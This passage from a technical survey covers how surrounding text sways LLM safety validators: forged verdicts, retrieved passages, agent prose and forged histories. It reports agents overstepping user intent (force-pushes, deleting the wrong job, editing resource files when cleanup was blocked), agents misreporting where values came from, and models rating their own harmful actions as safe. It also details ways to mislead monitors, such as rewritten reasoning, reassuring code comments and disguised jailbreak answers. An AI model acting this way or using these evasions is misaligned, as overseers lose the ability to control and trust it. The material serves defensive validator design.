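Hostile text can also leave the validator with no verdict at all. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the security company Tracebit planted short texts in decoy credentials to trigger the safety refusals of AI agents attacking a test network. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none of the runs with the planted text. Tracebit didn't test validators, but they can stop in the same way. In the phishing tests, a provider's content filter refused three calls to GLM judges, all for the same email. A system that treats a missing verdict as permission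 would let such content through.

### Does a clear rule protect a judge?

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between moderation and phishing to the kind of task. A moderation judge can check whether a request matches a listed hazard, but no single cue settles whether an email is phishing. A phishing judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, which could make a forged verdict more likely to change its decision.

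The results for Jev and the GPT judges fit this explanation, but those for the GLM judges fit it less well. The combined forgery got only 8% to 11% of flagged phishing past the GLM judges, not much more than the 2% to 9% for forged verdicts against LLM judges on moderation. Without an attack, the GLM judges also detected the most phishing, 77% to 81%, compared with 61% to 64% for Jev and the GPT judges. Skill at the task may therefore protect a judge as much as a clear rule does. The résumé tests also suggest that the model matters a great deal, since attackers' success ranged from under 1% to 52% across five models that all applied explicit criteria to the same material.

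The two tasks differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. A moderation request passed only if every hazard probability fell below 0.35, while an email passed if the probability of phishing fell below 0.5, so the attacker didn't have to lower the score as far for emails. Genuine emails also often carry results from earlier filters, which makes a forged result look less out of place. The researchers ran the forgeries on only two of the four tasks, so the explanation rests on one example of each kind.

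Moderation also involves some judgement, because one question requires the validator to estimate how much harm would result if the assistant complied. The request for a general explanation lowered GPT-6 Astra's estimate by an average of 1.41 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This supports the narrower explanation that the parts of a task that require an estimate are easier to influence than those that require a match.

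These results come from one preprint that tested one version of Jev on one collection of English emails, with no conversation history. The LLM judges wrote out their probabilities because the relay service didn't return token probabilities, and this may have made the judges look less robust. The fixed texts also don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. When the researchers adapted the text to each of 50 borderline moderation requests, they got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can use the study to decide which classes of text to test first, but the percentages won't predict how a different policy or model will perform.

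## How conversation history and surrounding text change a verdict

The attacks on the eight judges used text written to change a verdict. Ordinary text can also change one, such as an encyclopedia article, a clerk's earlier remark or an agent's account of its own work.

### Harmless documents that flip a verdict

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard model that checks the finished prompt reads those documents too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on five guards: three versions of Llama Guard, and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models running on Llama Guard's prompt. They collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets. Each guard judged every question both alone and with five related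 passages from English Wikipedia. The passages didn't make the questions less harmful, so a robust guard would give the same verdict both times.

The researchers' main measure is the flip rate $r$, the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. When every question is harmful, a flip either loses a correct "unsafe" verdict or corrects a wrong "safe" one. If $\nu$ is the share of flips that lose a correct verdict, the false negative rate changes by

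$$\Delta\text{FNR} = r\nu - r(1-\nu) = r(2\nu - 1).$$

The passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those flips went from right to wrong. The average false negative rate (FNR) rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those flips went from right to wrong, so by the formula its FNR rose by roughly 19 points.

The input test put the passages and the question together in the user's message, which the prompt told the guard to classify, so some of the flips may come from poor labelling. Real templates may share this flaw. But the researchers also had the guards judge fixed answers from eight models, with the passages again in the user's message, and 8.4% of those verdicts flipped. They checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% had replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The guards ranked differently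 on this test. Llama Guard 4 was now the steadiest of the three Llama Guards, and GPT-oss-20B, the second steadiest on questions, was the least steady of all five. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard that is stable on questions will be stable on answers.

The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions, many of which sound alarming, about 14% of the input verdicts flipped, and two-thirds of those flips corrected an error. An operator who tested only harmless traffic would therefore see an improvement. She et al. suggest that guards may associate informational prose with safe content or default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

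A single retrieved passage caused most of the verdict flips, and ten passages caused few more, so length is probably not the main cause. Neither remedy tested worked well. More reasoning lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. A prompt telling the guards to ignore retrieved text made flips rarer in most cases, but on questions, a larger share of the remaining flips ended in the wrong verdict for four of the five guards.

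*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for 13 judges. One of its test sets has 194 prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, each with a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. Shuffling the explanations so that they no longer matched the prompts did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The two studies are compatible. The explanations here were one-line definitions, much shorter than the other study's five passages of at least 1,000 characters each. The researchers also measured accuracy with F1, a score that combines how many unsafe prompts a judge catches with how many of the prompts it flags are actually unsafe. On a set that mixes safe and unsafe prompts, verdicts that flip in opposite directions can partly cancel out in that score.

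The matching explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. Alloula and colleagues expect context to influence a judge most when its verdict would otherwise be uncertain. If they are right, harmless background is most likely to change verdicts on unfamiliar material.

### Earlier text that sets a frame

An operator can bias a validator with one sentence in its instructions. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight judges grade the same 1,520 responses under four versions of the system prompt. One version didn't mention any consequences of the scores. The other three each added one sentence giving a different consequence: low scores would cause the graded model to be retrained, low scores would cause it to be permanently shut down, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

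The largest change was on borderline responses. One judge, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of them without an added sentence and 23.3% with the sentence about release, or about 15 fewer in a group of 150. The researchers had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter.

Their claim that leniency was systematic is weaker than it looks. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that total includes comparisons with no change, and in some of those the judge had flagged nothing to begin with. On the openly harmful responses from one of the three benchmarks, the shifts ranged from 5.3 points more lenient to 2.7 points stricter. The judges also flagged fewer harmless responses in most comparisons, so some of the leniency consisted of fewer false alarms.

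The judge's written reasoning showed no sign of the influence. A keyword search of 4,560 of the DeepSeek-R1 judge's explanations found no mention of the consequences. In the office example, if an operator told the reviewer that every refusal delays a supplier's payment, the reviewer might become more lenient without mentioning the delay in its stated reasons.

A user's earlier message can matter even more, often for good reason. In an experiment with 60 conversations, *DailySafe* (2026) edited one earlier user message to remove a risk and left the final request unchanged. In one conversation, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the edit changes the height of the user's vehicle from 2.26 to 2.00 metres. Across four current assistants, 70% to 83% of the replies that had intervened against the plan supported it once the risk was gone. The assistants were right to change, and they were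 not validators. Still, the result shows that a reply can depend heavily on one earlier message, so an attacker could gain a lot by forging one.

Earlier turns may also influence a model through their tone. *SafeMT* (2025) hypothesizes that chat models continue a pattern of detailed, cooperative answers when a harmful request arrives. Deleting the history would prevent this but would also hide harm that a user spread over several turns.

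### Approval that covers less than it seems to

Some earlier messages in a conversation can look like permission for a later action. Anthropic tested Claude Code's reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, but accepted something in the session that resembled approval without checking whether it covered the whole action. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as standing permission.

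The reviewer works in two stages, and the second introduces most of the misses. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged and can overturn a block. It reduced the false positive rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. Anthropic doesn't say which stage produced the consent errors. They could come from the second, because reasoning about an action gives the model more opportunity to produce a justification for it.

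Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A later release made some rules stricter. According to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, the reviewer now blocks commands that destroy a set of cloud resources unless the user asked for that specific set.

In the office example, suppose the assistant asks the clerk whether it can send the supplier a copy of the invoice, and the clerk answers "yes, go ahead". The assistant later requests the call that would send the contracts folder to an outside address. The reviewer detects that company files are about to be sent out, checks for permission, and finds the clerk's "yes", which covered only the invoice.

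To avoid the mistake, the reviewer has to compare the approval with the call one part at a time. The action matches, since both involve sending something. The recipient may match, if the address belongs to the supplier. But the clerk agreed to send one invoice, and the call would send a folder of contracts, so the reviewer should deny it. The input may contain other text that resembles permission:

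| Text in the reviewer's input | Who wrote it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer the invoice query | The clerk | A reply |
| "Yes, go ahead", after a question about the invoice | The clerk | Sending that invoice to that supplier |
| A remark that the clerk has agreed to share the contracts | The assistant | Nothing |
| A statement that the accounts department has approved | The author of the email | Nothing |
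| A saved note that this supplier may receive documents | The assistant, during an earlier task | Nothing, unless the clerk's original message confirms it |
| A notice that a background search has finished | A program | Nothing |

In the second row, a reviewer that reads only user messages and tool calls would see the clerk's "yes" but not the question the assistant had asked in prose. If the operator's software stores each question with its answer, the reviewer can see what the clerk agreed to.

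### The agent's own explanations

An agent often explains its actions as it works, and a reviewer may accept the explanation as evidence. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Such a claim may be an honest mistake, as when an AI office assistant misreads a clerk's request. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the reviewer's input so that the reviewer doesn't rely on it.

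*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports how far such explanations can mislead. The researchers took 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites and rewrote the agents' reasoning, but left the actions and observed pages unchanged. When judges assessed whether each agent had succeeded, the rewritten reasoning raised their false positive rate by up to 90%. A false positive here means accepting a failed attempt, which resembles a safety validator letting a harmful action through, although the study tested judgments of task success rather than safety.

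Invented claims of progress misled the judges more than changes in style did, which suggests that the judges treated the agents' claims as facts about the task. Warnings in the prompt and extra computing time for the judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. The operator's own software can check some of these claims directly, as it can with folder names.

When several agents work together, one agent's opinion can influence both another agent's answer and the judge that grades it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes a design that measures the two effects separately. Without this separation, a higher grade could come from a better answer or a more lenient judge.

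### A model that reviews its own earlier turn

A developer can also send the agent a follow-up message asking whether its last action was safe. This is easy to build, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. But the action then appears to the model as its own.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared three arrangements: a model rated an action given in the user's message in a new conversation, rated an action from its own previous turn, or produced and rated an action in a single reply.

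In one test, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and the projects' test suites showed which fixes worked. The ratings' AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The models inflated their ratings of failing fixes more than those of working ones, so the two groups' ratings overlapped more, and a stricter threshold can't fully correct for that.

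Safety judgements also shifted when work appeared to be the model's own. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure fixes, and kept only the cases where a model followed the comment. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a fix when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

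Telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias came from the action's position in the conversation and was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. On the bug-fixing test, ratings of another model's code stayed at 0.99 even when the code appeared in the rater's own turn. A developer who tests a reviewer only on a prepared file of actions could therefore miss the problem. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

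The tasks were short and simple, and the researchers didn't study long sessions or summarised transcripts, so the size of the effect in daily use is uncertain. The remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway, since the operator only has to start a new conversation for each review and put the action in the user's message. In the office, the same model could be both assistant and reviewer, as long as the reviewer doesn't continue the assistant's conversation.

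### When the history is not a true record

When a client program supplies the conversation history, as with Anthropic's Messages API, the history may contain turns that never happened. If the program runs on the user's device, the user can insert an approval or delete a refusal before sending the history. An agent with file access might be able to edit its own transcript in the same way. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.1.205 of Claude Code added a rule that blocks tampering with transcript files.

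Software can also present text as the user's by mistake. Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other services) as if somebody had typed them. They now count as task notifications and can't approve a pending action in auto mode. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that Claude Code sessions can message one another, so text the user didn't type can also arrive from other sessions.

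Scripts that customise an agent can interfere with the record too. Anthropic (2026) changed its cloud-based Cowork sessions in November so that a script that runs after a tool call can no longer replace the user's answer to a question. A separate change in October made a script's approval of an external tool call count as no answer, so the reviewer or the user still has to decide.

Persistent memory carries a false statement from one task to the next. Suppose that in March the office assistant read an email claiming that the supplier was cleared to receive contracts, and saved the claim as a note. In October the note appears under "memory" with no link to the email. The supplier would not need to send any hostile text during the October task. Bousetouane (2026), who works at a company that develops software for evaluating agents, warns in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that memory can preserve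 incorrect or malicious information. He gives this as a general caution and does not estimate how often it happens.

Summaries cause a related problem because they replace the original words. Since 30 October, Claude Code's desktop app and its extension for the VS Code editor have summarised conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that the user leaves idle. The agent continues from the summary if the stored copy of the conversation has expired. A summary of the office task might shorten the clerk's consent to "the user approved sending documents to the supplier". That wording would cover sending the folder, which the clerk never approved. The model that writes the summary has usually read the supplier's emails as well, and may mix their claims with the clerk's instructions. A reviewer checking for consent should therefore read the clerk's original messages.

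Even a formal record of consent can be wrong. According to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, a bug had permanently stored some of an organisation's remotely managed settings as accepted, although the program had never shown the user the consent dialog.

### Protecting the record

The simplest protection against a forged history is for the operator's server to store the conversation itself. The client sends only the new message and the conversation's identifier. The server adds the message to its stored copy, and the validator reads that copy. This prevents users from changing earlier messages, though they can still lie in new ones.

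If the client has to hold the history, the server can authenticate each turn. It uses a secret key $k$ to compute a short code from the turn's contents and the previous code:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{conversation}, i, \text{role}_i, \text{text}_i, t_{i-1}).$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output nobody can feasibly forge without the key. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the codes and rejects the request if any differ. Because each code depends on the one before it, the check detects whether somebody has altered or inserted a turn, or removed one from the middle.

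Checking the codes does not detect turns missing from the end of the history. If a clerk's last message was "wait, don't send anything yet", a client could drop that message and return a shorter history in which every code is valid. To prevent this, the server must also remember the latest code. Ordinary software has to make these checks before it assembles the validator's input, since a language model can't reliably compute the codes.

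Both methods protect the record of what arrived and through which channel. They don't show that the words are true or that the sender wrote them. An email that the clerk pasted into the chat would pass every check as part of her message. A false note in memory would also pass if the server had stored it without changes, so each note needs a link to the message or document it came from.

An operator can also label events that involved no person. In Claude Code version 2.1.205, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.205* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, notifications from background tasks began to state that no human input had occurred. Anthropic added this to stop Claude Code from acting on approvals that appear in a transcript but that nobody gave. If the office assistant's search of the shared drive finishes while the clerk is at lunch, the model can see from the notification that she has not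 answered.

The notice works only if the model takes it into account, and the release notes don't include data on how often it does. Tests by Liao and colleagues suggest that a label alone may have little effect. Claude Code has a stronger safeguard for scheduled tasks because the software itself classifies the message as a notification and doesn't let it approve anything.

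## Keeping untrusted text away from the validator

A role label or a warning leaves the text in the validator's input, where it may still influence the model. The developer can instead leave the text out, which is the simplest form of isolation. Isolation means building the input so that text from untrusted writers is absent or reaches the validator only in a restricted form. Two widely used products leave text out. Claude Code's auto mode, launched in March 2026, withholds tool results and the agent's prose from its reviewer. In December 2025, Google announced a reviewer for Chrome's browsing agent that doesn't see unfiltered web pages. Both reviewers check whether an action serves the user's request, which they can often do without seeing what the agent has read.

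### The office transcript before and after

According to Anthropic, the auto-mode reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's own messages, the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and everything the tools return. Anthropic's current documentation adds that the reviewer also reads the instructions in CLAUDE.md and that the software removes read-only calls, such as file reads and searches. This description applies to review requests that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's server now reviews the actions instead.

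In the office example, the same design would reduce the transcript like this:

| Item in the full transcript | Who wrote it | Does the reviewer receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that files leave the company only when the user asks | The operator | Yes |
| The request to answer the supplier's query | The clerk | Yes |
| A remark that the mailbox may hold the answer | The assistant | No |
| The searches of the mailbox and the shared drive | The assistant | No, because they only look something up |
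| The supplier's emails, one of which asks for the contracts | People outside the company | No |
| A remark that the supplier needs the folder | The assistant | No |
| The call that would send the folder to the outside address | The assistant | Yes |
| A description of that call as routine paperwork | The assistant | No |

The reviewer can still refuse the transfer using only the rule, the request and the call. The missing email could have explained why the assistant tried to send the folder, but it couldn't have made the call acceptable, because a supplier can't give permission on the clerk's behalf.

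The reviewer doesn't need to work out what went wrong, either. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, it misjudges what the action will affect, planted text has redirected it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The reviewer should block the action in all four cases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a similar office example, in which a calendar invitation leads an agent to look up a salary and then email someone outside the company. The system can refuse both actions without recognising the invitation as hostile, because the user never delegated either.

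### What omission guarantees

Split the context $c$ into the user's messages $u$ and the text that outsiders may have written, $m$. A reviewer that never receives $m$ computes

$$s = f(p, u, x),$$

so for a given action $x$, no change to $m$ can change the score. *CAGE* (2026), which proposes authorisation checks for agents, makes the same point about a gate that reads only validated records: its decision is independent of the attacker's text by construction. The guarantee comes from the code that assembles the input. It holds even if the reviewing model is easy to mislead, which is an advantage over training a model to ignore commands.

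The agent, however, still reads $m$ before it chooses the action. If $a$ stands for the agent's choice, then $x = a(u, m)$, and the score is really

$$s = f(p, u, a(u, m)).$$

Hostile text can therefore still influence the verdict by changing what the agent does, but the attacker's job is harder. When only the assistant reads the email, the attacker has to make the assistant request something that the reviewer would approve from the clerk's message and the call alone, instead of trying to persuade the reviewer directly to approve the folder.

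### Three versions of the input

Anthropic compared its design with two alternatives. When the company added the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its own behaviour. When the reviewer received only tool calls, it had the lowest false negative rate of the three, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because, without the user's messages, it could not distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

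The post gives no figures for the three versions, and with only 52 actions in the published test set, a small difference could be chance. The comparison also added prose and tool results together, so it can't show which of them made the results worse. The actions were not attacks, so the case for omission as a defence against injection rests mainly on the structural argument. The experiment suggests that omission did not reduce accuracy on this kind of action.

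Evidence from other reviewers is mixed. *ToolRosetta* (2026) reports the effect of removing the agent's stated reasoning from what guards for tool calls see. On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted instructions, Claude's false positive rate fell by 3.2 points and it caught as many harmful steps as before. The reasoning had been repeating the planted instruction, which made harmless steps look suspicious. Three other guards' false positive rates rose by 3.6 to 11.9 points. In a separate test with openly malicious requests, removing the reasoning lowered Gemini's detection rate by 4.4 points when Gemini couldn't see the user's request, but didn't lower it when Gemini could. That result supports Anthropic's decision to keep the user's messages.

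Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that the approving model caught more harm when it had more context, whereas in Anthropic's comparison the version with the least context caught more. They built 102 coding tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, each with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. When the approving model read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. With the full dialogue, including shortened tool outputs, harm fell to 17.6% but false blocks rose to 61.8%.

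The kind of harm probably explains the difference. The overeager actions Anthropic studied went beyond the user's request, which a reviewer can often see in the call. In the tasks by Wu and colleagues, the command was exactly what the user had requested, and the danger was in the program's code. A developer can't assume that a shorter input will make the validator more accurate for every kind of harm or every model. Even when the agent's prose improves average accuracy, it is a risk under attack because a hijacked agent writes it. In *Gaming the Judge*, rewritten reasoning badly misled the judges.

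### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The model that plans its actions has to read web content, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, describes a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action before the browser carries it out.

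The Critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. In Parker's example, a user is shopping for a T-shirt and the proposed action is to add one to the cart. If the Critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can try again. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

The Critic receives only metadata about the action, which Parker says ensures that it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". He concedes that it has less context but argues that its job is simpler, because it only has to approve or reject. A variant of the Critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may visit it. Google describes the Critic to corporate customers as a "secure gatekeeper" that vetoes the action if an injection tries to hijack the agent. This is the intended behaviour, and Parker doesn't report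 in his post how often the Critic is wrong.

"Metadata" is a looser term than "user messages and tool calls", and Parker doesn't list the fields. The choice of fields matters more in a browser than in a command line, because a command shows at least part of what it will do, while the effect of a click depends on the button, whose label was written by the page's author. If the metadata included the label, a hostile site could use it to pass a few words to the Critic. If the metadata gave only the site's address and the type of element, the Critic might not be able to distinguish adding a shirt to the cart from buying it. A developer could use facts that the browser establishes for itself, such as which site will receive a form. Chrome also doesn't rely on the Critic alone for purchases, since the agent is meant to pause for the user before completing one.

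### What the reviewer can no longer judge

Without tool results, the reviewer can't tell where the values in a call came from. If the clerk asks the assistant to send the supplier a copy of the invoice, the address in the call could have come from the company's records or from an impostor's email.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty strictly. In an incident from its internal log, a user told an agent to cancel a job. The agent queried the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might belong to someone else. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports similar strictness in a model that reviews calls flagged by an earlier check. The model doesn't receive tool outputs, so it can't verify where an argument came from and tends to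 keep the flag. This caution hurts users when the reviewer blocks a call whose argument was correct.

The operator's software can restore some of the missing information without restoring the text. In *ToolFence* (2026), the reviewing model receives a label identifying the source of each argument's value as the user, a named tool or the agent itself. The agent shouldn't supply these labels. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read and then claim that the value came from the user's prompt.

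Other decisions depend on what the omitted text says. *CAGE* includes a short proof of this limit. If an action is safe after one tool result and unsafe after another, a rule that doesn't read the result must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong in one case. For example, the clerk might tell the assistant to pay an invoice if the amount matches the purchase order. The invoice and the order are both tool results, and the reviewer sees only a call to pay €4,800, so even a better model couldn't tell whether the amounts match. If they match in 95 of 100 such calls, approving them all lets five wrong payments through, and denying them all blocks 95 correct ones.

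This problem is acute for commands that run other code. Wu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. One project's build instructions delete only the old files, while the other's also delete the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell which project would lose its source code.

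With auto mode on, harm occurred in 62.7% of the researchers' 102 dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without any approval step. In one case, the user asked for a database migration and the command also deleted three tables. The reviewer in these runs was an OpenAI model placed in Anthropic's software, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own reviewer. Restoring the tool results would have helped only where the agent had opened the harmful code before running it, and some of that code was in compiled programs that a model can't easily read.

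The reviewer may lack a fact as simple as whether a code repository is public, which affects what the agent may upload there. If the agent runs a command to find out, the reviewer sees the command but not its output. Anthropic's configuration guide therefore says the evidence must be something the reviewer can read, such as a user message saying the repository is public.

An agent's prose can reveal its intentions as well as disguise them, so a reviewer that doesn't see the prose might miss a harmful plan that begins with innocent-looking steps. Anthropic says that a separate monitor of the agent's reasoning could catch such a plan, while the action reviewer could catch an agent that hides its reasoning but takes a forbidden action. Developers can therefore remove prose from the action reviewer's input and still send it to a separate monitor, which doesn't need the power to approve anything.

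### Text that arrives inside the action

The reviewer has to read the action, which the agent writes after reading untrusted text. If hostile text has taken over the agent, it can also control what the reviewer reads, such as the subject and body of an email or the comments in a program. Brave, which makes a web browser with its own agent, keeps raw website content away from a second model, called an alignment checker, that reads the user's prompt and the agent's response. Brave warns that page content can still subvert the agent's response "to specifically attack the alignment checker model", and says that its design reduces the risk without eliminating it.

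Claude Code gives its reviewer less of the agent's writing than Brave does, since it removes prose and descriptions. It can remove a description because the description has no effect when the call runs. But it has to keep the contents of a program, since they determine what the program does. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to evaluate the program, so it also reads any comments in it. Cloudflare's tests showed that reassuring comments can make models miss malicious scripts, and a hijacked agent could add such comments to its own scripts.

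An argument in a tool call can also contain a false claim of permission. A tool might have a field for the reason behind a request, where the agent could write that the user asked for it. In the scenarios tested in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), such a claim was enough by itself to skip approval for a permitted kind of write. The approvers in that study were simulations and language models rather than people. The paper recommends building the approver's view from the call itself, giving every value a type, making invisible characters visible and listing every recipient. For the office assistant, software could pass the reviewer the recipient's address and the folder's identity in separate fields, and discard the reason field.

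Leaving out messages by role also fails when the clerk pastes the supplier's email into the chat, because the software keeps user messages. An attacker could encourage this by asking the recipient to forward a message to her assistant. The developer could provide a separate field for pasted material and withhold it from the reviewer, but people will still paste into the ordinary message box. CLAUDE.md can also carry untrusted text to the reviewer when a project comes from a stranger.

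### Actions that look ordinary

An attacker who knows that the reviewer can't see the email may stop trying to influence the reviewer and instead aim for an action that fits the user's request. The clerk asked for a reply to the supplier. A hijacked assistant could use the right tool and the correct address but include prices from a competitor's contract in the body. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that checks each argument against the user's intent, but it explicitly treats harmful text in a content field sent to an authorised destination as out of scope.

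A reviewer can sometimes catch this by reading the body. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, blocks outgoing text with sensitive details unless the user's own message authorised sending them to that recipient. But a price doesn't always look sensitive. The office reviewer might need the tool result showing that the figure came from a confidential contract, and the software removed that result from its input.

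The same kind of error can happen without an attacker. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation* points out that a wrong value can come from trusted material. For example, the assistant might look up the supplier in the company's own address book and copy the address from the line below. Keeping hostile text out of the reviewer's input does not prevent this mistake, and also hides the address book entry that would have exposed it.

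An agent can also cause harm through actions that nobody reviews. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks with deliberately unclear limits and examined 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to its reviewer, so even a reviewer with perfect judgement would have missed them. When the usual command for cleaning up old resources was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded those resources instead.

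Anthropic says an injection can succeed if it gets past a separate scan of tool results and then leads the agent to make a call that the reviewer classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. The company thinks this is much harder than defeating either layer alone. It is unclear how often such attacks succeed. None of 720 attempts succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack that worked in three of five runs.

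### Decisions that suit omission

The proof in *CAGE* suggests a way to choose what to leave out. The developer keeps the user's request and the proposed call fixed and asks whether changing the omitted text could ever change the right verdict. If it couldn't, the text can only mislead the reviewer. Otherwise, the reviewer needs at least the fact that changes the verdict.

| Decision in the office | Could the omitted text change the right verdict? | What the reviewer needs |
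|---|---|---|
| Send a folder that the clerk never mentioned | No | The request and the call |
| Delete files that nobody asked to delete | No | The request and the call |
| Send an invoice to "the supplier" | Yes, if it shows whose address this is | The address in the company's records |
| Pay an invoice if it matches the order | Yes | The two amounts, extracted by software |
| Run a program that the clerk named | Yes, if it shows what the program does | The program's code or its effects |
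| Approve a summary of the supplier's emails | Yes | The emails |
| Decide whether an incoming email is phishing | The email is the content under review | The email |

Omission works best for the first two decisions, which include some of the most damaging actions an agent can take. The rule must also require permission to come from the user's words, as the office rule does. If the rule instead allowed any transfer with a legitimate business reason, the reviewer would have to check the reason, and the supplier's email would become relevant again.

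The middle three need specific facts, which software can often supply without passing on the surrounding text. A supplier that could write a persuasive email has little room to persuade in a field that accepts only a number. It can still enter a false number, so the invoice amount has to be compared with the company's own order.

For the last two, the reviewer has to read what outsiders wrote. So do guard models that check users' messages and detectors that search web pages for injections. The developer can still remove everything around the text, such as earlier verdicts or the agent's opinion of the email, but the email's author can always address the validator.

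## Giving the validator the context it needs

Some harm shows only across several messages, or in the relation between a request and its answer, so a validator needs the surrounding text to detect it. Suppose a hijacked office assistant sends a supplier twenty short replies in a week, each mentioning one price from a competitor's contract. Each reply looks ordinary on its own, but together they reveal the price list.

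### Judging an answer together with its request

Anthropic met this problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. An earlier version used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read only the main model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the pair. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking segments of a longer text and had the main model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of an answer that calls chemical reagents "food flavorings". The answer looks innocent without the request, which shows what the words stand for.

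Disguising an attack makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches as the main model produces it, each time with the full conversation. A request split into fragments often becomes detectable in the answer, because the main model tends to reassemble the fragments in a form that looks like a cipher.

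Paid testers then tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is a little under half the rate per query.

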